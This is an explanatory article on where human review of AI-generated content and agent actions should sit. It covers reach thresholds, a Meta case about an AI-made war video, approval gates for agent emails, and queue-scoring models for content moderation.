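# Human Review of AI Outputs When They Gain Reach, Rather Than When They Are Generated

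## Where an AI output can be reviewed

Human review of AI outputs means that a person judges whether something an AI system has produced breaks a rule or could do damage, and can stop, restrict or label it. The output may be a paragraph, a film clip, or an action such as sending a message. People cannot review everything. Google's filmmaking tool Flow alone made more than 500 million videos in about six months after its launch in May 2025, according to a company statement cited in Adwave's *AI video generation statistics 2026* (2026). That is roughly 2.7 million a day. One response is to leave most outputs to automated checks and save human review for the few about to reach a large audience or have large effects.

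Online platforms have done something similar for years through content moderation, the removal or restriction of material that breaks a platform's rules. Most of the evidence on the method comes from these platforms, and most of the posts involved were made by people rather than AI systems.

*Reach* is the number of people who see an output. Platforms usually publish views instead, which can count the same person more than once. An *amplification point* is a step at which an output's audience or effect can grow sharply, such as publication or the moment a recommendation system begins showing a post to strangers. A *reach threshold* is the level of views, shares or predicted views at which an item goes to a human reviewer. A *classifier* is an automated model that estimates how likely an item is to break a rule. *Generation-time review* means that a person or a classifier checks an output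 when the system produces it, before anyone else receives it.

### One video, from prompt to repost

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of wrecked, smoking buildings. Text across it read "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa. The video was AI-generated and seems to have first appeared on TikTok. A user took the case to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* records in unusual detail who could have reviewed the video, and when.

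The clip began as a prompt, presumably a request for a bombed city. A reviewer at that stage would have had only one sentence to judge, and a film student could have typed the same one. Blocking it would have prevented every later harm, but it would also have blocked the film student. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on context, so a filter that checks only content will refuse some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, however strict it is.

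Companies that run video generators put classifiers at the point of generation. OpenAI built two automated barriers for Sora 2, a video model whose app it closed in April 2026. The first blocked a request if a classifier flagged its text or images. The second examined the finished clip, including its frames and a transcript of its sound, before the user received it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the company ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Depending on the category, the second barrier caught between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe clips, and it let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless ones.

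Those rates are good, but they have little bearing on Haifa. The harm there came from the claim that a picture of ruined buildings was live footage, and nobody had made that claim when the picture was generated. The picture itself contained no hate speech or pornography. OpenAI concedes that some deceptive content depends too much on context for classifiers to detect easily. If the test rates held in ordinary use, which they may not, a generator making a million harmless clips a day would also wrongly block between 9,000 and 54,000 of them, and rechecking those by hand would be a large job.

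Posting adds an account, a caption and a date, which in this case would have been reassuring. Factly's *AI-generated videos are being shared as real visuals* (2025) traced one clip of Haifa burning, quite possibly the same one, to a TikTok post whose description said the clip was AI-generated, so a careful human reviewer could well have approved the post.

That reviewer would also have had many other posts to check. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how TikTok numbers its posts and used this to collect nearly every post from sampled minutes. From that sample, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* estimates that there were 269 million posts on a single day in April 2024. TikTok's own tags marked at least 0.5% of them, about 1.3 million, as containing AI-generated material. The average video ran for about 20 seconds, so watching the whole day's posts once would take about 190,000 people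 eight hours each without a break.

TikTok has thousands of safety staff, but software reviews content first. The company told California's attorney general in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) that automated systems check each item before it goes up. If they find no violation, the item becomes visible. If they find a clear violation, they remove it. Unclear cases can go to a person.

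A post can next be reviewed when its first viewers see it, and most posts never get far beyond them. Steel and colleagues found that the most common view count was around 100, while the mean was about 2,500, so a minority of very popular videos must be pulling up the mean. These viewers are the first outsiders who can report a post or comment that it is fake. But this evidence comes slowly, because about half of all posts drew no comments and the median commenter arrived about 30 hours after posting. A reviewer who acts at this stage can still keep a post from spreading beyond its small initial audience.

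Strictly speaking, the amplification point is when a platform recommends a post widely. Far fewer posts reach this stage, and by then a reviewer can see the view count and any reports, and can compare the post with what journalists have established about the event. TikTok tells California that its systems may send videos with "a high number of views" to moderators for further review. Review at this stage can't undo the views a post already has, but it can prevent more.

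When someone reposts an output elsewhere, the sequence starts again, often with less information attached. AFP's fact-checkers traced fake clips of damage in Tel Aviv and at Ben Gurion Airport to a TikTok account that produces AI content, according to *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025), an AFP report carried by The Star. The clips had spread widely on Facebook, Instagram and X. People cropped the watermark of Veo, Google's video model, out of another fake before sharing it, according to AAP's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*.

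The Haifa clip gained its "Live now" text on Facebook, where a page with 161,000 followers posted it. Because the page already had an audience, posting was itself an amplification point. A classifier flagged the video the same day and queued it for independent fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta flags more possible misinformation than the fact-checkers can review. Six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not rank it high enough for a human reviewer. It passed 700,000 views. Meta's policy staff first examined it after the Oversight Board had taken the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be worth adding.

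The Board disagreed, holding that the post should have carried Meta's "High Risk AI" label, which only in-house staff can apply. Weeks later, it also found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled. The added text may partly explain the missing labels, because Meta extends a fact-checker's rating only to identical and near-identical copies.

Meta had a classifier's flag, user reports and a rising view count on the post, but nobody reviewed it. In another case, an AI-manipulated video of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting a gambling-style game drew more than 600,000 views. The Oversight Board found that neither a user's report nor the later appeal to Meta had led to human review. A reach threshold leads to review only if someone is available to act on it.

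### An agent's email

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Suppose an agent drafts an email that tells a colleague a project deadline is close and asks them to open a link. The agent then sends the email.

At the draft stage, a reviewer can see an email's wording and recipient, but that may not be enough to tell whether it is harmful. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which is just a regular email. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model writing the text does not see. They conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. A reviewer who opens the link knows more than one who reads only the draft, and the recipient's mail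 scanner may have still more information, because it has a list of bad addresses.

Unlike the video, a message reaches its full audience as soon as it is sent, so nobody can watch it spread through a small trial audience before deciding whether to review it. Once it has gone, the remaining defences are the recipient's email scanner and the recipient's own suspicion. A mailing to 50,000 customers has wide reach, but a single message with false payment details can cost a company a great deal even if only one person receives it. A person therefore has to review the message before it is sent, at what designers call an approval gate, where the agent must stop until someone approves the action.

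### Who checks what

"Human review" can refer to three different arrangements. In the first, a person checks every output before release. In the second, which could be called triage by classifier, a machine checks every output and people check the doubtful ones. In the third, review by reach, people check only the outputs that gain an audience, regardless of how the classifier rated them earlier.

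Public statements can blur the difference between human and automated review. TikTok tells California that it reviews content before it is posted, but software does this review. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that checking everything by hand is relatively rare and confined to some high-risk settings. It is expensive, and users may resent it.

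Triage sends an output to a human reviewer when the classifier is uncertain, while review by reach does so when enough people have viewed it. Triage misses outputs that the classifier wrongly approves with high confidence, and these stay up unless a user complains. Review by reach can catch them if they get enough views, but it misses the borderline clip with a dozen viewers, which triage might have sent to a person on the first day. Large platforms use both methods. TikTok sends moderators the items its software cannot settle as well as the popular ones. Meta ranks posts for its reviewers by severity, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. The Sora app used a similar mixture before it ended. Automated scans covered the whole feed, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) reserved human review for "the highest-impact harms".

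In all of these mixtures, automation does most of the removing. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, and automation accounted for 178.0 million of them, according to APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026). Over the same period, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos after further review, more than the 6.0 million it removed without automation. Removal counts understate the human work because they leave out the videos that moderators watched and allowed. Even so, a good part of what reviewers do at this scale must be correcting the classifier's errors.

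### Early or late

The argument for early checks is that they can stop all of the harm, because a clip that never leaves the generator can't be viewed or copied by others. Automated checks at upload come close to this for the violations they can recognise. TikTok reported that over 96% of its automated removals in 2024 came before a single view. There is also no reason to wait when material is harmful however it is used, as AI-made child sexual abuse material is. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for this material in AI Snake Oil, although they think most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

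Early checks could also use more information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes verifying users, for instance by their institution or through identity checks like those banks carry out, so that hard-to-fake context is available when a request arrives. This helps when the person making the request intends harm. It would have done little in the Haifa case, where the clip's maker seems to have been candid and the deception came from whoever reposted it.

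Later review directs limited reviewer time to the outputs that affect the most people, and gives reviewers better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an analyst looking back over an account with hundreds of queries can judge intent far better than a filter that checks one query at a time, and may also have an actual attack to examine. The drawback is that some people have already seen the output or clicked on it. Ofcom acknowledges that platforms' moderation limits the viewing of prohibited content but does not guarantee that nobody sees it.

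*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the two computer scientists, objects to blanket rules in either direction, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. That seems right, but it does not tell a company with a fixed number of reviewers where to put them. That depends partly on how much work a reach threshold saves, since a threshold low enough to catch everything would leave reviewers with just as much to check. It also depends on how much harm outputs do before they reach the threshold, or without ever reaching it, as a forged picture of a pupil may do when it circulates in one school. For agents, it is not yet clear what a threshold would count, since emails have recipients and bank transfers have amounts, but neither has views.

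## How much work a reach threshold saves, and how many views it misses

A review takes up a reviewer's time, and it pays off only if the item breaks a rule and people would otherwise have gone on viewing it. A platform should therefore send an item to a person when

p × s × R > c

Here p is the probability that the item breaks a rule, s is the harm per view of a violating item, R is the number of views still to come, and c is the cost of the review. The left-hand side is the expected harm that a review would prevent.

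Suppose a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each item, so c is about 17 cents. If one item in a hundred breaks a rule and the platform values the harm of each violating view at one cent, a review is worth its cost when the item will get more than about 1,700 further views. If a classifier estimates p at 10% for an item, that threshold falls to about 170.

Of the four quantities, c looks the easiest to measure. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) multiplies review time by the hourly wage and finds that all the AI models it tested cost far less than people, which is why software can estimate p for every item. But wages understate c when reviewers are busy, because each item sent to them delays the others. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) counts this delay against admitting a post to review, so the threshold for admission rises as the queue grows.

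The hardest quantity to measure is s. *Hard Questions* (Schultz, 2018) gives Facebook's version of the formula, in which total impact equals views of violating content times impact per view. Schultz, then the company's head of analytics, said that Facebook could not numerically compare the impact of different harms, such as hate speech and graphic violence, and ranked them partly by judgement. Meta has since assigned numbers to severity. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a score that adds a constant to an item's predicted future views and multiplies the sum by the item's severity. The constant allows very severe items to score highly even when few people are likely to see them.

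Reach affects the result so strongly because it varies so much. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests a rule that leaves out reach and sets the cost of a review at 0.4 to 0.9 times the cost of a wrong decision. Even at 0.4, a review is worthwhile only if the software has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. With reach included, a mistake on one post can cost a million times as much as the same mistake on another, so a post with a 1% chance of error may be well worth checking.

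The rule assumes that an item stays up unless a person removes it. But if a classifier is 99% sure of a violation, the platform can remove the item automatically, and a reviewer would help only in the 1% of cases where the classifier is wrong. Lykouris and Weng therefore measure the loss a review can prevent as the smaller of the expected loss from leaving the item up and the expected loss from taking it down. This measure often favours borderline items over those with the highest p. In the rest of this section, p refers to items that the software has left up.

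### A million outputs

How much work a threshold saves depends on how unevenly views are spread. Suppose every item gets at least one view and the share of items with more than v views is v^(-a). This is a power law, and a smaller a means that views are more concentrated on a few items. Taleb and Douady (2014) show in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* that the top fraction q of items then holds q^((a-1)/a) of the total. With a = 1.134, the top 1% of items draw 58% of views, the average item gets a/(a-1) views, or about 8.5, and the median item gets fewer than two. The 58% figure matches the top 1%'s share of engagement (likes, shares and comments, not views) among English-language posts in a Facebook study described in Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*.

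Now let a person review each item the moment its count passes a threshold T. The share of items reviewed follows directly from the definition:

share of items reviewed = T^(-a)

The views that a removal could still prevent are those beyond T. An item gets a view beyond its v-th only if its total exceeds v, which happens with probability v^(-a). Adding up these probabilities from T upwards gives the average number of later views per item. If views are treated as continuous, the sum is the integral of v^(-a) from T to infinity, which is T^(1-a)/(a-1). Dividing by the average of a/(a-1) views per item gives

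share of all views that come after the trigger = T^(1-a)/a

At T = 1, the formula gives 88%. The other 12% consists of each item's first view, which a review triggered by views cannot prevent.

| Threshold T | Items reviewed | Reviewer hours per million items | Share of all views after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54% | 45 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 3.3 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.24 | 26% |

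At 30 seconds each, reviewing all one million items would take about 8,300 hours. With a threshold of 1,000 views, reviewers look at 396 items and finish in about 3.3 hours. The threshold saves more than 99.9% of the work but misses 65% of the views. Items that never reach 1,000 views account for 60 of those 65 percentage points, so faster reviewing would not reduce that share. The other five points are the first 1,000 views of each item that reaches the threshold.

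A review may take longer than thirty seconds. Avadhanula and colleagues report that about 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million items a day for Meta in late 2021, or roughly 133 each. If they all worked eight-hour days, they had more than three and a half minutes per item. At that rate, the million items would take about 60,000 hours to review and the 396 about 24, but the threshold would save the same proportion of the work.

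The model also gives the R used in the decision rule. An item that has just passed T views gets T/(a-1) more on average, about 7.5 times as many as it already has. At the prices in the earlier example, an item with a 1% chance of breaking a rule is worth reviewing at about 220 views. The typical item gets far fewer further views than the average, though. Half of the items that pass 1,000 views stop before 1,850, so most reviews prevent very little and a few prevent a great deal.

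### Five policies compared

Suppose that 10,000 of the million outputs break a rule. A classifier flags 50,000 items, including 8,000 of the violations, so p is 16% for flagged items and about 0.2% for the rest. Each policy below gets 3.3 hours of reviewer time, enough for 396 items, except the policy of reviewing everything. Under the policies that ignore reach, people review items before anyone has seen them.

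| Policy | Items reviewed | Violations found | Violating views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Random sample | 396 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Highest p first | 396 | 63 | 0.6% |
| Reach threshold alone | 396 | 4 | 35% |
| Reach combined with p | 396 | 56 | 45% |

Reviewing everything means not applying the decision rule and spending most of the effort on items that hardly anyone will see. On Facebook in 2023, each reviewer would have had to check about four million posts a month, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite.

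A random sample prevents almost nothing, but it can reveal what the classifier misses. Platforms use samples mainly for measurement. Facebook (2019) says it samples by view, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be picked than a post seen once. In the worked example, 40% of draws by view would pick an item with more than 1,000 views, compared with 0.04% of draws by item.

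Reviewing the items with the highest p first finds more violations than any other policy with 396 reviews, and a platform that judged itself by the number of removals would probably choose it. But most flagged items get few views, so it prevents less than 1% of violating views. With enough staff to review all 50,000 flagged items, which would take 417 hours, it would prevent 80% of violating views, while a reach threshold using the same hours would prevent only 62%. The case for a threshold on reach alone therefore depends on reviewers being scarce.

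At 396 reviews, the threshold prevents 35% of violating views by finding only four violations. The 35% is an average over many batches. With so few violations, one very widely viewed item can account for most of the views prevented, and in a batch without one the share would usually be lower.

Combining reach with p gives each item its own threshold. Expected future views rise in proportion to views so far, so an item with half the p can collect twice as many views before a person reviews it. With 396 reviews available, a flagged item goes to a reviewer at 80 views and an unflagged one at about 6,100. For the same amount of work, the share of violating views prevented is ten percentage points higher than with reach alone.

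Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, also found that ranking videos by p multiplied by either recent or predicted views worked better in a simulation than ranking by p alone. The simulation used the real daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos and let reviewers check between 1% and 20% of the queue. However, the researchers drew each video's p at random, so the simulation cannot show how real violations are spread across popular and obscure videos.

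### When views grow during the wait

The figures so far assume that a reviewer decides the moment an item passes the threshold. If views grow tenfold while the item waits, an item that entered the queue at 1,000 views has 10,000 by the time of the decision, and removing it prevents only later views. The threshold of 1,000 then prevents 26% of violating views, the same share as instant review at 10,000.

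It still requires far more work, because reviewers check 396 items instead of 29. The other 367 stop gaining views before they reach 10,000, so removing them prevents no views. If views grow by a factor g during the wait for review, the share of views prevented is multiplied by g^(1-a). Review therefore prevents about 9% less than an instant review would if views double during the wait, and 27% less if they grow tenfold.

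The model probably underestimates these losses. It assumes that an item's expected future views are proportional to the views it already has, however long it has been up. Real posts usually gain views more slowly as they age, so by the time a post reaches the threshold, review may have few views left to prevent.

### If the assumptions fail

The 35% figure holds only if violations are equally common at every level of reach. Gocmen and colleagues make a similar assumption and say they did not formally test it. If violations are half as common among items that pass 1,000 views as among the rest, the threshold prevents 22% of violating views. If they are twice as common, it prevents 50%. A platform could find out which case it is closer to by comparing violation rates in random samples of popular and obscure items.

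The example also treats harm as proportional to views. If every violation did the same harm however many people saw it, a threshold of 1,000 would prevent at most 0.04% of the harm.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of violations, the 35% falls to 28%. They may also remove harmless items, and at a threshold of 1,000 these are popular ones. Of the 396 items, 392 break no rule, so a reviewer who wrongly removes 5% of harmless items would take down about 20 of them, along with about three real violations. Lykouris and Weng avoid this problem by assuming that a reviewer always sees how harmful a post is.

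The thresholds themselves don't carry over to real platforms. The average item in the example gets 8.5 views, while Steel and colleagues found an average of about 2,500 on TikTok. Matching that average would mean raising the model's minimum from one view per item to about 300, which would raise the threshold that sends 0.04% of items to review from 1,000 views to about 300,000.

On YouTube, a threshold of 1,000 views would save much less work than the table suggests. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that 13% of videos have more than 1,000 views. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 1,080 hours per million videos instead of 3.3. *How big is YouTube?* reports that about 4% have at least 10,000 views, so raising the threshold to that level would cut the number of reviews by a factor of about three, compared with almost fourteen under the power law.

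The power law can also exaggerate the biggest hits' share of views. In the example, the top 0.1% of items draw 44% of views and the top 0.01% draw 34%. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that these shares were 58.8% and 22.7% on Kuaishou and 28.9% and 6.8% on Bilibili, two Chinese video platforms. Under the example's other assumptions, reviewing the top 0.04% of videos on Bilibili could not prevent 35% of violating views, because even the top 0.1% draw only 28.9% of views.

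The value of a is also uncertain. Taleb and Douady show that samples tend to understate concentration, because a huge item enlarges the total as well as the top group's part of it, so each extra view raises the measured share by less as the item grows. When a is 1.1, the top 1% hold 66% of the total, but samples of a million items show about 58% on average. The Facebook figure could therefore come from an a of 1.1. A threshold of 1,000 would then prevent 46% of violating views, although much of the difference would come from very large hits that most batches don't contain. For Ukrainian posts, Northeastern University reports that the top 1% received only 45% of engagement. That implies an a of about 1.21, at which the same threshold would prevent 19% of violating views.

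## Deciding which item a human reviews next

On a large platform, more items usually qualify for human review than reviewers can open in a day. The items wait in a *review queue*, a list ordered by software. *Turnaround time* is the time from an item's entry into the queue to the decision on it. Better ordering can spare a platform from hiring many more reviewers. Gocmen and colleagues estimate that saving even 1% of reviewers' time frees thousands of hours a day at a company that employs tens of thousands of them.

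### From report to decision

In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe Facebook's queues and a simulator they built there to test changes to them. The unit of work is a job, which is one review task for one piece of content. A user's report or a classifier's flag creates a job. If someone reports a whole page, the system may create separate jobs for individual posts on it. Two people who report the same post at different times can create two jobs, so the number of jobs can exceed the number of posts.

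Software sorts jobs into queues by language, region, content type and suspected violation. One queue might hold suspected hate speech from a single country. Reviewers can work only on queues they have the skills for, so Portuguese speakers who don't know Arabic can't help with an Arabic backlog, even on a quiet day. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a group of queues (a segment), then a queue within it, then the top job in that queue. The reviewer can judge the content harmless, act against it, or pass the job to someone else. A video that needs repeated checks goes back into the queue and reopens later.

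The order within a queue changes as new information comes in, especially view counts. An item near the bottom in the morning may be near the top by noon. Engineers choose how often the software re-sorts each queue and how many jobs the queue can hold.

Ranking by importance can leave some jobs waiting forever, and Facebook's researchers tested two remedies. The first, for queues with a deadline, scores each job by its estimated probability of needing escalation, plus a term that grows with the time it has waited. Giving waiting time more weight reduces missed deadlines but delays urgent jobs. The second remedy gives each segment of jobs a fixed share of reviewers' time. In one simulation, most of the valuable jobs were in segments A and C. With few reviewers, finishing A before B, and B before C, worked best. With more reviewers, that order sent the extra time to B while valuable jobs in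 C waited, and reserving 60% of the picks for A and C together worked better.

Reviewers can also choose the order themselves, as Reddit's volunteer moderators do. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) found that some moderators put users' reports ahead of anything software has flagged, while others care only about clearing the whole queue, in whatever order. Any order works if the queue is short enough to clear. Meta says Facebook's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and often ended up looking at mild or plainly harmless posts.

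### Three scoring rules

Gocmen and colleagues list three scoring methods that large platforms have used or studied. As before, p is the probability that an item breaks a rule.

- The probability rule ranks items by p alone. LinkedIn has deployed it.
- The velocity rule ranks them by p times the views in the most recent period. Meta has deployed it.
- The prediction rule ranks them by p times the predicted remaining views. The researchers who built Facebook's simulator considered it.

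Three invented posts show how far apart these rules can be.

| Post | p | Views in the last hour | Predicted remaining views | Velocity score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam comment | 90% | 50 | 100 | 45 | 90 |
| Fading news clip | 20% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Spreading rumour | 10% | 300 | 40,000 | 30 | 4,000 |

The probability rule sends the scam comment to a reviewer first, the velocity rule sends the news clip, and the prediction rule sends the rumour. If the forecasts are right, reviewing the rumour prevents by far the most views of violating content on average, even though it is the post most likely to be harmless.

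The prediction rule is the previous section's decision rule without severity and review effort. Makhijani and colleagues include both in a measure they call review value, roughly the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A five-minute review of a video must therefore prevent ten times as much harm as a thirty-second review of a comment to have the same review value.

The velocity rule is robust because it doesn't depend on a forecast, but under it reviewers keep getting posts that have already peaked. The probability rule can rank an item before anyone has seen it because it needs no view data.

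All three depend on p, and p can be good enough for ranking items but too poor for removing them automatically. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Any cutoff on a classifier's score that caught most of the hate speech also caught a great deal of harmless text. Yet about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Even in the highest 0.5%, 38% of tweets were offensive but not hateful, so a person still had to tell the two apart.

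### Covering the most widely seen posts

Facebook's researchers also simulated a queue that ignores p altogether. The aim was for people to look at most of the posts whose distribution was above some high percentile, whether or not anything seemed wrong with them. They measured success by *coverage*, the fraction of those posts that people reviewed. The score was

s = V × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

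V is the post's predicted number of views. The three probabilities are a classifier's estimates that the post is about civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the weights w set how much each topic counts.

With all three weights at 4, a post that is certainly about an election ranks as if it had four times its predicted views. The multiplier falls to two at 50% certainty, and at 25% or less the post gets no boost. The formula uses only the largest term, so a post about both health and COVID-19 gets only the larger of its two boosts.

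Reviewer time is fixed, so a higher weight brings more civic and health posts to reviewers and leaves more of the other popular posts unreviewed. In the simulation, a weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage, with a modest fall in overall coverage. The researchers hid the scales on their charts to protect company data, so outside readers can't tell how large that fall was.

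This is close to pure review by reach, but coverage is an odd target because checking a popular recipe video raises overall coverage as much as checking an equally popular false cure. The topic weights correct for this only to the extent that the chosen topics are where the harm is.

### When it pays to wait

The velocity and prediction rules can both waste reviews on posts that would have stopped spreading anyway. Gocmen and colleagues show this with an example small enough to work by hand. Two posts arrive in each period, and there is time to review only one. Each post does some harm in every period it stays up, which can be read as expected violating views in thousands.

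| Post | Cost in first period | Cost in each of the next four periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| BlueVideo | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RedVideo | 3 | 6 | 27 |

One of the two arrivals is always a Text. The other is equally likely to be a BlueVideo or a RedVideo. Nobody can tell which it is until its second period, when a RedVideo spreads widely and a BlueVideo stops spreading.

Ranking by current cost puts the new video first, since its current cost is 3 and a Text's is 2. Ranking by expected remaining cost does the same, since a new video costs (3 + 27) / 2 = 15 on average and a Text costs 10. A new video arrives every period, so reviewers never get to a Text. Every Text incurs its full cost, and the average cost is 10 per period. Half of the reviews go to BlueVideos, which would have cost only 3 each without review.

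Now suppose that reviewers leave every new video alone for one period. If it turns out to be Red, they deal with it before it starts doing 6 units of harm a period. If it turns out to be Blue, it needs no review, and they take the newest Text instead. Every video now does 3 units of harm, and half of the Texts go unreviewed and do 10 each. The average is 3 + 5 = 8 units per period, 20% less than without the wait, even though every video does some harm.

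The result depends on how much harm a video does before it is reviewed. If the harm in the first period exceeded 5, reviewing immediately would be better. Waiting an hour would be a mistake for a clip that gets most of its views in its first hour.

A review has a hidden price, namely what the same time would have saved if spent on another item. Gocmen and colleagues call this price γ. In the example it is 10, because a spare review would go to a Text. The price also limits how much an item's future should count in its score. If the item takes off later, the platform can stop it then, at a price of γ. In this example their index works out as

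index = cost in this period + expected value of min(γ, future cost)

A new Text scores 2 + 8 = 10. The cap reduces a RedVideo's future cost from 24 to 10, so a video that has just turned out to be Red scores 6 + 10 = 16. A new video scores 3 for this period plus half of the capped 10, for a total of 8. Reviewers should therefore take RedVideos first, then Texts, and leave new videos alone, which is the better policy found above. Without the cap, a new video would score 3 + 24/2 = 15 and go ahead of the Text.

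The full method computes γ by solving an optimisation problem and considers every path that an item's views might take. Gocmen and colleagues prove that its shortfall against the best possible method grows at most roughly with the square root of the system's size. In an overloaded system, total loss grows in proportion to size, so on a large platform the shortfall is a negligible share of the total. The proof assumes that arrivals and staffing are steady, which is not true of real platforms.

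For everyday use they propose a simpler score:

p × (views in the last period + predicted value of min(γ, remaining views))

This is the velocity rule when γ is zero and nearly the prediction rule when γ is very large. Values in between mainly affect long shots. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of getting another 100 million views and will otherwise get none, while a second post with the same p is certain to get 500,000. Under the prediction rule, the long shot's forecast is a million views, so it goes first. With a cap of 9.9 million, its forecast falls to about 99,000 and the second post goes first.

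The researchers tested this score in the YouTube simulation from the previous section, with its 14,041 real view histories and random violation probabilities. They trained their forecasting model on half of the videos and drew the arrivals from the other half. About 100 items joined the queue each simulated day for 500 days. The cap was 9.9 million views, a total that only 1% of the training videos exceeded.

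Whether reviewers could handle 1% of arrivals or 20%, the capped score led to at least 3.6% fewer violating views than either the velocity or the prediction rule. A platform could instead match the older rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The percentage saving in hours is larger because extra reviews bring diminishing returns, as in the previous section's model, so preventing even a small percentage of views can take a lot of extra reviewing.

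A saving of that size would be valuable if it held up on a live platform, but the test cannot show whether it would. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, and an agreement between Meta and MIT paid for the research. The gain persisted when the researchers deliberately distorted the violation probabilities, though it was weaker on artificial data meant to resemble online advertising. A more basic limit is that the YouTube data are daily. They can show whether waiting until the next day is worthwhile, but platforms also have to decide whether to wait another ten minutes.

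### Why popularity is hard to predict

Gocmen and colleagues also ran a version of their rule that was given every video's future views, and it allowed far fewer views of violating videos than the version using forecasts. Part of that gap comes from an imperfect forecasting model, but even a perfect model would leave some of it, because much of what makes a post popular, such as friends sharing it or the platform recommending it, happens after the forecast.

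The wide range of view counts also makes prediction harder. The least popular video in the YouTube data had 18 views and the most popular had 509 million. A model trained to predict remaining views without a cap had a root mean square error (a measure that penalises large misses heavily) of 4.0 million views on the training videos and 1.9 million on the test videos. Models normally do better on the data they were trained on, but this one did worse because the training half happened to contain one extremely viral video.

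With the cap, the errors fell to about 371,000 and 416,000. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a target that never exceeds 9.9 million leaves less room for large errors. But the cap also discards a distinction that reviewers don't need, since somebody should look at a post whether it is heading for 20 million views or 200 million.

Moderation also prevents platforms from collecting the most useful data for predicting spread, because once a post is removed, nobody can learn how far it would have spread. The violating posts with complete view histories are the ones moderators missed, and a good system misses few. Platforms can deliberately leave some violating posts up for measurement, but then more users see them. Virality models are therefore trained mostly on ordinary posts. If violating posts spread further, say because outrage makes people share them, the forecasts will be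 too low for the posts that reviewers most need to see.

Early view counts help a platform predict how popular a post will become, and each new count reduces the uncertainty. Makhijani and colleagues mention a Facebook system that predicts popularity from a post's early growth and other features. But the platform gets these counts by showing people the post, so waiting for a better forecast means some people will see it before anyone reviews it.

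A platform may also know a post's reach and still not act on it. In the Twitter data, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets with more early engagement were no more likely to be removed. If anything, the ones people were most likely to see were the least likely to be removed.

### Why busy reviewers mean long waits

Good ordering cannot make up for too few reviewers, and delays become severe even before the work exceeds the time available. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a proposal to move one queue to reviewers in Texas. The move raised the work assigned to those reviewers from 96.4% to 99.6% of their 1,660 available hours, and average turnaround time rose from about 3 minutes to about 22.

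The 3% increase in work made the average job take seven times as long because jobs arrive unevenly. A burst of reports creates a backlog, which reviewers can clear only in the time that new jobs don't need. They had 59 spare hours before the move and seven after it, so the same backlog took more than eight times as long to clear, and the next burst was likely to arrive before it was gone. Quiet spells can't make up for busy ones, because idle reviewers can't start on reports that nobody has filed yet.

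In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals,

average turnaround time = average review time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of available time that reviewers spend on jobs. At 50% utilisation, a job takes twice as long as the review itself. At 90% it takes ten times as long, and at 99% a hundred times. For the Texas proposal, the formula predicts a rise of about 8.4 times. That is close to the simulated sevenfold rise, considering that Facebook has thousands of reviewers with different skills and that its arrivals and staffing change all the time.

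A platform that wants decisions within minutes has to pay some reviewers to sit idle part of the time, so 99.6% utilization is too high, even though it keeps the wage bill down. The platform needs the most spare reviewer time in the languages of countries that are about to hold elections.

The formula no longer applies above 100%, because the backlog grows until items drop out as people stop viewing them. This is the situation in the YouTube test, where reviewers could handle at most a fifth of what arrived. For the Texas reviewers, the order of the queue mainly affected how long each job waited, but in an overloaded queue it also determines which items nobody ever reviews.

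### Keeping items out of a full queue

A platform can also limit what enters the queue by training a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to people, an approach called *learning to defer*. Most versions assume that each handover carries a fixed penalty and that the person answers immediately. Lykouris and Weng instead count the delay that each handover causes for other items.

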